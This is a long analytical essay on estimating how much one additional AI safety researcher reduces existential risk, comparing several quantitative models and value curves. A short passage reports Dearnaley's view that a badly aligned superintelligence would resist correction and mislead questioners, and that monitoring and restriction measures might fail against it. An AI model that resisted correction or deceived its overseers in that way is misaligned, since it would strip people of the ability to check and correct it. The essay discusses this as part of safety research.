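In an invented case, a full solution would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, doubling the field would solve 10% of the problem, and 1,000 people work on it. Doubling the field then cuts the risk by 1 percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. One more person is a thousandth of that doubling and so averts 10 microdooms. The scoring system that 80,000 Hours publishes, in which every two points represent a factor of ten, gives the same answer. These inputs score 16 for scale, 6 for solvability and 6 for neglectedness, and 80,000 Hours converts the total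 of 28 into a 0.001% cut in existential risk, which is 10 microdooms. It advises against relying on such absolute figures and uses the scores mainly to compare problems.

The formula can't be wrong as algebra, since the middle quantities cancel. The assumptions come in when somebody puts a number on solvability.

The most important assumption is that each doubling of the field solves the same share of the problem, however large the field already is. If going from 1,000 people to 2,000 solves 10% of the problem, so does going from 2,000 to 4,000, although that takes twice as many recruits. Progress is then logarithmic in the size of the field. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) points out that the three-term formula is compatible with any shape of progress until someone holds scale and solvability constant.

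If every researcher solves the same amount of the problem, whether the field has 1,000 researchers or 10,000, the size of the field does not affect the value of adding one more. Doubling the larger field solves ten times as much as doubling the smaller one, so solvability is ten times higher, neglectedness is ten times lower, and the two changes cancel. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, and it would be right if returns were constant. 80,000 Hours responds that people take the best opportunities first. It thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically across a whole problem, and that increasing returns are more common inside a single organisation.

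Even with a logarithmic curve, dividing the value of a doubling evenly among the recruits only approximates what each one adds. The first recruit adds 1.44 times the average, and the last adds 0.72 times the average. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the estimate.

The framework defines solvability in one place as a share of the whole problem and in another as a share of the *remaining* problem. This ambiguity matters more as more of the problem is solved. If researchers have solved a tenth of alignment, 10% of the whole is 10 percentage points and 10% of the remainder is 9. If they had solved 80%, the figures would be 10 and 2.

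The estimate also depends on how resources are defined. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people working directly on a problem, and accounts for other people's contributions by lowering its solvability score. If academics in neighbouring areas contribute as much as the dedicated alignment field, doubling the dedicated field raises total effort by only half. If progress is logarithmic in total effort, that increase produces 58% as much progress as doubling total effort would.

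Multiplying three best guesses can also go wrong when the quantities depend on one another. finm illustrates this with a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin flip. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. Multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of success, about a half, values an hour's attempt at $250. The attempt is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that is practically impossible. Estimates for alignment could have the same problem to some extent if extra researchers would make the fastest progress in the cases where the field would have succeeded without them.

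### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

80,000 Hours usually estimates the solvability of problems that need new ideas by judgement, ideally with a survey of experts. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tried instead to derive it from how little anyone knows about the difficulty of these problems.

He starts with a simplified problem that takes a fixed amount of effort to solve. Until people have put in that much, none of it is solved. Nobody knows the required amount, even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

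Cotton-Barratt suggests treating the probability as spread evenly over orders of magnitude. The difficulty is then as likely to lie between 10,000 and 20,000 person-years as between 100,000 and 200,000. This is called a log-uniform distribution. If *a* is the least effort that could possibly be enough and *b* is the most that could be needed, then for any total effort *z* between them,

**chance of a solution by effort *z* = ln(*z* ÷ *a*) ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*).**

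Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the fraction measures how far *z* has travelled from *a* to *b* on a logarithmic scale. Doubling *z* always adds ln 2 to the top of the fraction, so every doubling adds the same probability, ln 2 ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*). The value of one more unit of effort is the slope of this curve:

**chance added by one more unit = 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*b* ÷ *a*)).**

The only part that changes as people do more work is *z*, so when total effort doubles, the value of another unit halves.

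Suppose solving alignment would take between 1,000 and 10 million person-years. Both limits are invented, but the range is wide enough to include the earlier estimates for steam-engine safety and Apollo. Each doubling of effort then adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of a solution.

| Total effort (person-years) | Chance of a solution | Average chance per person-year, in millionths | Chance added by the next person-year, in millionths |
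|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.5% | 38 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 25 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.11 |

The average value divided by the marginal value equals ln(*z* ÷ *a*), where *z* is effort and *a* is the minimum effort. The marginal value is therefore higher than the average until effort reaches about 2.7 times the minimum. Beyond that point, the average overstates the value of further work by a growing factor, which is nearly seven at a million person-years.

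These are the chances before anyone starts work. Researchers have now put in roughly 10,000 person-years without solving alignment, which rules out the easiest cases. Cotton-Barratt therefore cuts off the part of the range below *z* and spreads the probability over the rest, so the chance added by another unit becomes 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*b* ÷ *z*)). In the example that is 14 millionths, or 2.9 microdooms after multiplying by the invented necessity factor of 0.2.

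This is higher than the average of 2 microdooms per person-year in the first worked example, but the two figures come from different models. In the all-or-nothing model, partial progress has no value, so the first 10,000 person-years have only shown that alignment isn't one of the easy cases.

The figure of 2.9 also assumes that people need the solution as soon as the extra year of work is finished. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents a model of AI risk that instead divides by the total effort the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. An extra year of work today makes the difference only if everyone else's work would fall just short without it. If the field will have done 100,000 person-years by then, the extra year is worth 0.29 microdooms, a tenth as much. Future growth of the field therefore lowers the value of joining it today.

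For a problem like fusion there is no such cut-off, and the benefit of extra research is getting the solution sooner. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) works out this case. If funding grows steadily, the benefit per extra dollar is roughly

*B* × *p* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y* ÷ *z*)),

where *B* is the yearly benefit of having a solution, *R* is yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposes a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time people have spent a hundred times as much as they have so far. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22.

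Cotton-Barratt's formula has the same three parts as the 80,000 Hours formula: scale (*B*), neglectedness (1 ÷ *R*) and solvability (*p* ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *z*)). He hadn't set out to reproduce the informal three-part approach then in use, and he took the match as some evidence that the approach is robust. The match with the current 80,000 Hours formula is weaker evidence, because he also developed the quantitative version that 80,000 Hours adopted.

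Estimates of difficulty therefore matter less here than in the share-based calculation. If *y* rises from 100 times present spending to 10,000 times, the value of another dollar only halves, whereas the share-based calculation would divide the credit for each person-year by 100. Thomas Kwa makes a related argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, putting the practical range of solvability at two or three orders of magnitude, compared with four in the 80,000 Hours scoring system.

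Cotton-Barratt allows two exceptions. A problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, in which case *p* is close to zero. Or it may be so clearly out of reach, like sending people to other stars, that success isn't plausible at the present level of effort. People who think the alignment field is working on the wrong kind of idea would put alignment in one of these two groups, and the logarithmic model is not evidence against their view.

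### Testing the logarithmic curve

The log-uniform distribution is meant for people who don't know the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty. As a rough condition, Cotton-Barratt suggests that they should put no more than 30% probability on any tenfold range of difficulty. The invented range above covers four factors of ten, with 25% on each, so it meets the condition. Someone who is 60% confident that alignment will take between 30,000 and 300,000 person-years does not meet it and should use that belief directly.

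Even for people who pass, a flat distribution with sharp edges is an odd belief, and a bell curve on the logarithmic scale is more natural. As a test, suppose the middle estimate is 100,000 person-years and the standard deviation is a factor of ten (these numbers are also invented).

| Doubling of total effort | Chance added, log-uniform | Chance added, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 7.5 points | 2.2 points |
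| 10,000 to 20,000 | 7.5 points | 8.4 points |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 7.5 points | 11.8 points |
| 1 million to 2 million | 7.5 points | 6.2 points |

Between 10,000 and 2 million person-years, the two differ by at most a factor of 1.6, which is tolerable in a calculation this rough. Near the lower edge, they differ by a factor of more than three. Cotton-Barratt similarly says that the flat approximation to his curve is rarely off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

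A large block of routine work would weaken the assumption more. If a problem needs an unknown discovery plus 1,000 units of predictable work, less than 1,000 units of effort can't solve it, and much of the probability of solving it may lie just above that number. Extra work then has increasing returns up to that point. Alignment could be like this. Dearnaley expects a long final stage of reducing the failure rate after researchers know what to do.

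Returns to talent could also increase. One commenter on the 2022 career estimate imagined that even a researcher a hundred times better than any other couldn't solve alignment alone, but that a whole organisation might. Someone with this view would expect little from the next few recruits and a great deal from a well-organised hundredfold expansion. A logarithmic curve doesn't allow for that, because each doubling adds the same amount and a hundredfold expansion is just under seven doublings.

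Records of finished research could test whether difficulty follows the assumed distribution. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution and whether there were real cases to apply it to. The same question applies to the log-uniform distribution, which is closely related and also makes the value of further effort fall as 1 ÷ *z*. Cotton-Barratt had hoped to estimate the exact shape from a broad class of solved problems, but his derivation rests on ignorance about how hard a problem is, not on such data. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* he warns that the logarithmic assumption "was doing quite a bit of work" and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions.

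A log-uniform distribution over the problem's difficulty is still a better starting point than a single best guess. Suppose people treat Dearnaley's implied total of 100,000 person-years as exact, and a group adds 2,000 person-years before the deadline. If everyone else does 99,000, the group appears to deserve credit for the entire solution. If everyone else does 50,000, it appears to achieve nothing. Under a log-uniform distribution from 10,000 to 10 million person-years, the group has a 0.3% chance of making the difference in the first case and 0.6% in the second. finm uses this kind of reasoning to warn that point estimates overstate the value of joining a final push. Cotton-Barratt replied that they can also understate it, as they do in the second case. finm uses the log-uniform distribution for convenience and thinks the true distribution is almost certainly different.

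### Three models from 2023

A 2023 post applied simple models of this kind to AI safety careers and measured the results in microdooms. Its estimates were 49 microdooms for one more career with logarithmic returns, 10 with linear returns, and a mean of 286 when a few people do most of the good. The author called the models extremely naive. Much of the spread comes from comparing marginal values with averages.

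The logarithmic model supposes that 350 people work on AI safety, and that a workforce of 100,000 would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points. Fitting a curve that starts at one person gives

risk averted by *n* people = 20 points × ln(*n*) ÷ ln(100,000).

Going from 350 people to 351 averts about 49 microdooms. On the same curve, the first 350 people reduce the risk by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each. Using this average as the value of joining the field would overstate that value by a factor of 5.9, even if every assumption in the model were true.

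The mean of 286 is an average of this sort. The third model assumes that the existing 350 people have cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The mean is 10 points divided by 350, however unevenly they contributed. A commenter noticed that the results didn't depend on the ideal size of the field, and asked whether one more person shouldn't matter less if that size were 10 million instead of 100,000. In the logarithmic model, an extra person would matter less, averting 35 microdooms instead of 49. The third model can't show this because it only divides up what people have already done.

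The third model adds a distinction between the typical researcher and the mean. In this model, the median researcher averts 31 microdooms, and one at the 90th percentile averts 269, still below the mean of 286. A newcomer with no idea how good she will be can use the mean as her expected value. Once she has evidence that she is typical of the field, she should use a figure much closer to the median.

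The linear model assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, so each of the 9,650 recruits averts about 10 microdooms. Under the logarithmic curve, the same growth would cut the risk by only 5.8 points. The first recruit would avert 49 microdooms, the last 1.7, and the average recruit 6.

The figure of 350 is out of date. McAleese's 2025 count came to about 1,100 people, including non-technical staff, and *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes an estimate from 80,000 Hours of a few thousand people working on the most important risks from advanced AI. If the rest of the logarithmic model stays the same, the figures become:

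| People in the field | Average per person | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 291 microdooms | 49 microdooms |
| 1,100 | 111 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 46 | 5.8 |

The value of one more career has fallen by about two-thirds on the first of the newer counts and by nearly nine-tenths on the second. Part of that drop comes from differences in who is counted, since a wider definition raises the headcount even if nobody joins the field. On the same curve, growth from 350 to 1,100 people has averted another 2 percentage points of risk.

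The post concluded that on every model one more professional averts at least one microdoom. That still holds for the mean newcomer in the table. Combining the logarithmic curve with the third model's uneven distribution gives an estimate for a typical newcomer, if recruits vary as much as existing staff do. The median recruit's effect is then 31/286 of the curve's marginal value, which is 1.7 microdooms in a field of 1,100 and 0.6 in a field of 3,000. The conclusion also assumes that a larger workforce could remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 1% would have to shrink every answer these models give.

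### Where the value of a doubling comes from

Each of these calculations needs an estimate of how much safer the world would be if the field doubled. The 2023 logarithmic model assumes that growing the field from one person to 100,000 would reduce risk by 20 points. That growth takes 16.6 doublings, so the model gives 1.2 points per doubling. The author chose both the 20 points and the 100,000 as settings that readers could change.

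The Global Priorities Project's 2015 interactive tool asked users to estimate the inputs themselves. If the total risk is 10%, a doubling averts 10% of bad scenarios, and the community eventually has 10,000 people (all made-up answers), then a doubling averts 1 percentage point of risk, and one person's share is 1 microdoom. One early user complained that his confusion about the chance of making a difference had become confusion about the inputs. The reply was that it is much easier to intuit a plausible range for each input than for the final answer. That may be true, but users who don't know what a doubling would do learn nothing new about it by entering a guess.

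The tool's makers expected its answers to be accurate to within a few orders of magnitude. They used the eventual size of the community because the method divides by all the work done before people need a solution. A commenter objected that early researchers matter more per person, since people who arrive near the end can't always speed up the work. The makers agreed that they had left out early work that sets a field's direction and work that has to happen in sequence. They guessed that accounting for these would change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

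The university student's 2026 career estimate assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts risk by 5% in relative terms, a figure it attributes to a forum commenter who suggested 5–10%. This appears to be the person who pointed out the difference between average and marginal value in the 2022 estimate. There, the commenter said the marginal answer might be a bit smaller than the published one if a doubling was worth a 5–10% relative reduction. The commenter used the number to illustrate the arithmetic, but four years later it became the default in a calculator. The student said that nobody had measured this parameter and that it was the one they had least confidence in.

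In a later comment the student described this input as 7% for each doubling of *staff*, which is different from a doubling of cumulative effort. If the field has been growing by 21% a year, its past work amounts to nearly six years at the present staffing level. If the staff doubled and kept growing at that rate, cumulative effort would be only 17% higher after one year than without the doubling, and 61% higher after five. A percentage that is right for a doubling of cumulative effort would therefore be too high for a doubling of staff, at least for several years.

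The published result doesn't quite follow from the stated inputs. The inputs give about 0.02 microdooms for the career, but the reported dollar value implies 0.03 or 0.04. Using 7% raises the answer to just under 0.03, so the calculator may have used a higher figure than the one in the text.

With Samotsvety's actual risk figure of 25%, a 5% relative cut is 1.25 percentage points per doubling, almost the same as the 1.2 points in the 2023 logarithmic model. Yet the career is worth about 0.6 microdooms rather than 49, roughly 80 times less.

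Most of the gap comes from what each model compares the newcomer with. In the 2023 model she is one of 351 people, so she makes the field 1/350 larger. In the 2026 estimate she adds 1.7 effective years to a total of 15,000, an increase of about 1/8,800, or 25 times less. The student discounts for inexperience by counting the first two years at 0.3 and the next two at 0.7, based on data from Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output, or 30% of the average each.

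The rest of the gap comes from replaceability. The 2023 model assumes that the field grows by one person. The student counts only 30% of the value, a judgement call that allows for someone else filling the post. The student's evidence is that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of people who end up working in research grows by a factor of 1.25. More people want to join than find places, which suggests a high rate of replacement unless the unsuccessful applicants would have been much worse at the job.

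The near-agreement on a doubling is not very reassuring, because one figure is a setting chosen for a simple model and the other is a forecast multiplied by a number from a forum comment. But two estimates can agree about what the whole field could achieve and still differ by a factor of 80 over how much one person adds to it, so anyone comparing them should check the per-person figures first.

All of these estimates also assume that doubling the number of researchers lowers the risk. Commenters on the 2026 estimate said its biggest omission was the possibility of harm, because safety research can make AI easier to sell and so speed up its development. The student suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%, which gives an expected cut of 8%. With even odds, the expected effect would be zero. One critic thought that adjusting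 the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why some past safety work did harm, and that newcomers should have one before they start. A calculation for the average recruit can't supply that theory, because the headcount rises by one whether the recruit's project is useful or harmful.

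## What an unfinished solution is worth at the deadline

The deadline for solving alignment is when someone builds an AI system that could cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned. If researchers have solved only 40% of the problem by then, the share-based formula still counts their work as 40% of the benefit of a full solution. With the invented necessity factor of 0.2, that is 80,000 microdooms out of 200,000. This is right only if the benefit is proportional to the share solved, and there are good reasons to expect that it isn't.

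### Four value curves

A value curve shows what fraction of the full benefit people get for each share of the problem solved. The four curves below are made up for illustration. On the S-shaped curve, the odds of success are even when half the problem is solved, and they triple with every additional 10 percentage points. The last curve falls linearly to −20% when 40% is solved, then rises linearly to 100%.

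| Value curve (invented) | 10% solved | 25% solved | 40% solved | 100% solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10% | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| Threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| S-shaped | 1% | 6% | 25% | 100% |
| Dips first | −5% | −12.5% | −20% | 100% |

The case for the proportional curve comes from ordinary safety engineering, where people fix flaws one at a time and each fix helps a little. Suppose an AI system has ten flaws, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90.4% with all ten flaws, 94.1% if researchers fix four, and 100% if they fix all ten. Fixing four therefore gains 3.7 of a possible 9.6 percentage points, or 39% of the full benefit.

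If the flaws are more dangerous, and each has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, fixing four raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 1.6%, which is only 1.5% of the full benefit. Anyone who uses the proportional curve for a problem like this assumes that the total risk is fairly low.

On the threshold curve, partial work is worth nothing until it is good enough. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley gives a reason to expect a threshold, though not necessarily at 100%. A sufficiently well-aligned superintelligence would want to find and fix its remaining faults, while a badly aligned one would resist correction. He calls the first group a basin of attraction because systems that start inside it move towards better alignment. It is hard to tell whether a system is in the basin, since one inside would answer questions truthfully but one outside would mislead people as well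 as it could.

The threshold may also depend on how capable the first dangerous system is. Dearnaley thinks that monitoring and restricting misaligned AI could work quite reliably on systems near human level, but compares using these measures on a superintelligence to securing a bicycle with a lock that anyone can crack. The same partial solution could then be worth a great deal if the first dangerous system is about as capable as people, and almost nothing if it is far more capable.

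Uncertainty about the threshold makes the expected benefit rise more gradually with the share solved. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 100%, a share of 40% would have a 40% chance of being enough, and the expected benefit would be proportional to the share solved. But anyone who expects superintelligence to exploit whatever gaps remain would put most of the probability near 100%.

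The S-shaped curve suits a problem in which luck matters and research improves the odds. Doubling even odds to 2 to 1 raises the chance of success from 50% to 67%. Doubling odds of 1 to 1,000 raises it only from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the same improvement in the odds raises the chance of success about 170 times as much in the middle of the curve as near the bottom. *Success without dignity* argues that people aren't stuck at the bottom, because AI could turn out many different ways and luck could be enough to avoid a takeover, so every improvement helps. Someone who considers failure almost certain would read the same curve as a reason to expect little from further work. Counting progress in doublings of the odds turns the curve into a straight line, but a doubling near the bottom still saves very few people in expectation.

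### When nearly right is worse than wrong

Brian Tomasik makes the argument for the dipping curve on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI with goals unrelated to human values, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might kill everyone without taking any interest in minds like ours. In what Tomasik calls a near miss, an AI that developers have aligned almost correctly might fill the future with such minds but get something important about them wrong.

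He gives two examples and warns that both are oversimplified. In the first, developers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximise them, but an error reverses the sign and the AI minimises them instead. A more accurate description would make this result worse. In the second, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, and it builds slightly abnormal brains that suffer from severe mental illness. Each mind would suffer much less than in the first case, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering, but there could be an astronomical number of them.

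A staff member on Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign made a sign error of this kind in writing. Hackers had sent the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, a fake Google security warning. The staff member replied that the email was "legitimate" and that Podesta should change his password. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Reducing Suffering points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

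The risk of a near miss is roughly zero with no alignment research, because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values, and it is zero again with perfect research. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research increases it up to that point and reduces it afterwards. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at a tax rate of either 0% or 100%.

His curve covers only the risk of near misses, so it doesn't show that partial alignment is worse overall. He doubts that near misses clearly cause more suffering than other failures. An AI that had learned most of what people value might avoid the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate tortured animals if that were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create fewer conscious minds than a well-aligned AI would. The sign error could still make near misses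 worse in expectation, even at a very low probability, because its outcome is so much worse than the others.

Tomasik shows that, for someone concerned only with reducing suffering, even a very small chance of a reversed goal could outweigh the benefit of giving an AI the intended one. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Giving an AI the goal of preventing suffering can then remove at most that millionth, while reversing the goal would produce nearly all of the rest. If the chance of reversal is above about one in a million, the expected effect is harmful. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and holds no firm view on whether concern for suffering does harm overall. The calculation also leaves out the happiness that a well-aligned AI could create, which most people would count as a large benefit.

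The share-based calculation gives every existential catastrophe a value close to zero, so it cannot distinguish a future full of torment from a quick extinction. Research that replaced one with the other would avert no microdooms. The estimated value of an unfinished solution can fall below zero only if the calculation also measures how bad each catastrophe is.

Someone who accepts the argument doesn't have to oppose alignment research. Error-correcting computer memory and independent checks of an AI's goals would make sign errors less likely, and Tomasik thinks that promoting more research on near misses would probably do more good than changing the total amount of alignment research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists designs that reduce near-miss risks among the most robust ways to prevent suffering on a vast scale. The dip is therefore a stronger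 reason to change which safety research people do than to change how much they do.

### How far the field might get in five years

Dearnaley hopes there will be at least five years before true AGI, and asks how much of the problem researchers could solve by then. If the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, its cumulative work will be about two and a half times as large after five years, which would raise the share solved from his rough estimate of 10% to 25%. Growth of 50% a year would make it about four times as large and raise the share to 40%, but he considers neither share enough.

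The arithmetic is correct. Five years of 20% growth multiplies the total by 1.2<sup>5</sup>, or 2.5. Five years of 50% growth multiplies the *workforce* by 7.6, but the total grows less because it includes all the work done before the expansion. If growth was 20% a year until then, that past work is about six times the latest year's. The next five years would add nearly 20 times the latest year's work, multiplying the total by 4.3, or by 4.0 if growth is smooth rather than in yearly steps.

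The projection assumes that each future person-year solves as much as an average past one. On that assumption, raising growth to 50% would cut the time needed to finish the problem from 12 or 13 years to seven and a half. Both estimates are too low if people have already solved the easiest parts, and too high if researchers keep getting more productive. For example, if output per person has been rising by 10% a year and continues to, the share solved would reach 40% in five years with only 20% more staff each year.

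Faster growth could reduce output per person. At 50% a year, more than half of the field would have joined within the previous two years, and experienced researchers would have to spend time training them. Dearnaley accepts that this would cause inefficiency but points out that some technology start-ups have grown that fast for several years. He thinks money is the main limit, since there are plenty of applicants. The training programme MATS received 460 applications for summer 2023 and more than 1,220 a year later. Applications to another programme, MARS, rose from 319 to 658 during 2025. These figures don't show how many applicants could do useful research within five years.

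The value of the extra growth depends on the curve. Moving from 25% solved to 40% adds 15 points of benefit on the proportional curve in the table and 19 on the S-shaped one. It adds nothing on the threshold curve and lowers the benefit by 7.5 points on the curve that dips.

An unfinished solution might also help by persuading governments to delay superintelligence. Dearnaley suggests that when 40%, 50% or 80% of the work is done, researchers might have enough evidence to convince them. They could show which methods still fail, estimate the damage, and explain that a solution is coming. Partial work would then have some value even if only a complete solution would work, because it would postpone the deadline. But that value would depend on governments agreeing to a pause and enforcing it, and their willingness to do so might not rise in proportion to the share solved.

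### Why an expected share is not a chance of success

Dearnaley's projection uses a single total of 100,000 person-years. Suppose instead that the total, *T*, is log-uniform, the distribution introduced in the previous section, between 20,000 and 2 million person-years. These limits are invented. After *z* person-years of work, researchers have solved *z* ÷ *T* of the problem, or all of it if *T* is smaller than *z*. The expected share solved is the average over all possible values of *T*.

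After 10,000 person-years, no possible problem is finished. The average is

10,000 × (1/20,000 − 1/2,000,000) ÷ ln(100) = 0.495 ÷ 4.605 ≈ 11%.

After 40,000 person-years, the chance that the problem is solved is ln(40,000 ÷ 20,000) ÷ ln(100), or 15%. The solved cases count as 100% and contribute 15 percentage points to the expected share. The unfinished cases contribute another 21, bringing it to 36%.

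Both expected shares are close to Dearnaley's 10% and 40%, but the second hides very different situations.

| Person-years the problem needs | Chance | Share solved after 40,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000–40,000 | 15% | 100% |
| 40,000–80,000 | 15% | 50–100% |
| 80,000–400,000 | 35% | 10–50% |
| 400,000–2,000,000 | 35% | 2–10% |

If only a complete solution prevents a catastrophe, the expected benefit is 15% of the maximum, not 36%. The other 21 percentage points come from partial progress on unsolved problems. An expected share equals a probability of success only when every unfinished case counts as zero, or when benefit is proportional to the share.

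In this example, the choice of curve affects the estimated value of extra work much less than that of the total. Without faster growth, the field would reach 25,000 person-years instead of 40,000. The extra 15,000 raise the expected share from 26% to 36% and the chance of a complete solution from 5% to 15%, a gain of about 10 percentage points in each case. The gains are similar because one more person-year adds 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(100)) to the chance of a complete solution and very slightly less to the expected share.

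The two curves don't agree below the minimum. Going from 10,000 person-years to 20,000 raises the expected share by 11 points, but the chance of a solution stays at zero. Their agreement also depends on the log-uniform distribution, so someone with a different belief about the difficulty can't assume the two curves will give similar results.

### Comparing two dates

*The impact you might have working on AI safety* avoids shares altogether. It asks whether alignment will be solved before someone builds a dangerous AGI, and how much one researcher changes the chance of that. The post comes with an online calculator that takes five inputs:

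- the probability that AGI arrives at each possible date
- the probability that it kills everyone if nobody has solved alignment
- the probability that alignment is solved at each possible date
- the fraction of the field's progress that comes from the researcher's organisation
- how much the researcher speeds up that organisation, allowing for whoever would otherwise have had the job.

In the first and third inputs, the probabilities may add up to less than 100%, since AGI might never arrive and alignment might be impossible. The model stops at 2100. In the model, alignment counts as solved only when a method exists and is cheap enough for every developer to use.

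Let *q*(*t*) be the probability density for a lethal AGI arriving at time *t*, which is the density for AGI multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone. Let *p*(*u*) be the density for solving alignment at time *u*. The chance of catastrophe is then

**∬ *q*(*t*) *p*(*u*) d*t* d*u*, taken over all cases where *u* is later than *t*, + P(lethal AGI arrives) × P(alignment is never solved).**

The first term covers solutions that come too late, and the second covers problems that no researcher can solve. The published formula has the condition the other way round, as *t* > *u*, which would count the cases where alignment came first. That contradicts the model's assumption that a solution prevents the catastrophe, so the reversal is probably a slip.

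A researcher's speed-up, *s*, is the organisation's fraction of progress multiplied by her effect on the organisation. While she works, the field makes 1 + *s* years of progress in each calendar year, which brings forward the whole distribution of later solution dates. Her counterfactual impact is the chance of catastrophe without her minus the chance with her.

Suppose her organisation produces 2% of the field's progress and she makes the organisation 1% faster (all figures in this example are invented). Then *s* is 0.0002, and over 20 years she brings the solution forward by 0.004 years, or about a day and a half. If AGI has a 4% chance per year of arriving around the time alignment is solved, the chance of it arriving during that day and a half is 0.00016. If an unaligned AGI has a 25% chance of killing everyone, she averts 40 microdooms over those 20 years.

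The model can also include any effect she has on the date of AGI. If her research brought AGI forward by the same day and a half, her impact would be roughly zero.

With the author's inputs, the estimate is that humanity has a 13% chance of extinction and that a lifetime of research at a medium-sized safety organisation averts 30 microdooms. The author said these inputs weren't well informed and asked readers to check the code. A commenter replied that choosing the inputs was the hard part.

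The date of a solution is probably the hardest input to estimate. *Safety timelines* describes a meeting in London at which fourteen people drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard and then tried to do the same for solving alignment. Very few had thought about when alignment would be solved, and the few who gave a date expected a solution within about 15 years. Estimating a date instead of a share avoids confusing partial progress with success, but it doesn't show how much work is left.

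The model also treats alignment as either solved or not, and assumes that progress towards AGI doesn't speed up alignment research. The second assumption has become harder to defend now that AI agents do some of that research. If more capable AI brings the solution closer, the dates of AGI and of the solution will tend to move together, and multiplying their separate probabilities will give the wrong chance that alignment is solved first. The author wasn't sure which way more realistic assumptions would move the result.

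### Working on early deadlines

The log-uniform example can supply the missing dates if we know how fast the field grows. With 10,000 person-years done so far and growth of 20% a year, it gives these results:

| Years until dangerous AI arrives | Total effort by then (person-years) | Chance of a solution in time | Chance added by one extra person-year today, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | 5% | 8.7 |
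| 10 | 62,000 | 25% | 3.5 |
| 15 | 154,000 | 44% | 1.4 |

An extra year of work has the largest effect with a five-year deadline, because the field will have done the least work by then, though the chance of success is also lowest. Research that helps only with a five-year deadline is therefore a better choice than equally useful research for a 15-year deadline, as long as the early deadline is at least a sixth as likely as the later one.

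Cotton-Barratt made this argument in 2015. He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in the following 50 ("later"), and wrote the relative value of the two kinds of work as

**value of soon work ÷ value of later work = relative likelihood × relative usefulness of working today × (total later effort ÷ total soon effort).**

Work today may be more useful for early AI than for later AI because researchers have a better idea of what early AI will look like. A few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute compared the two, and their median estimates were 0.22 for likelihood, 1.5 for usefulness and 10 for effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely. But their estimates for effort ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would put the product anywhere from about 0.5 to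 10, and below 1 work on later AI would be more valuable.

His second model reverses it too. In this model, work today attracts more people and funding, so a 1% increase in total work remains a 1% increase however long the field keeps growing. With logarithmic returns, that increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes. In the table above, it would add 0.2 percentage points in every row. Total future effort then no longer affects the comparison, but the amount of work already done on each problem does. The median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on later AI about 50% more valuable.

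Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He leaned towards more work on early AI, partly because people dislike spending years on preparations that will probably make them look foolish. The 0.22 is now out of date, since his "soon" period runs to 2035 and many people expect AGI before then. A higher likelihood of early AI would strengthen his case. But a deadline can be too early for extra work to help. In the log-uniform example, the field would have done only about 14,000 person-years of work after two years, less than the easiest possible problem needs, so one more person-year would make no difference on a threshold curve.

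Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) objects that the usual argument for early deadlines leaves out the benefits of having more time. Money and staff can grow, and people have longer to work out which problems matter. They might also hire AI systems as researchers for an extended period. The value of surviving may also depend on when AI arrives. The note estimates that avoiding an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, mainly because the earlier date makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. The share-based calculation misses this difference because it gives existential success the same value at every date.

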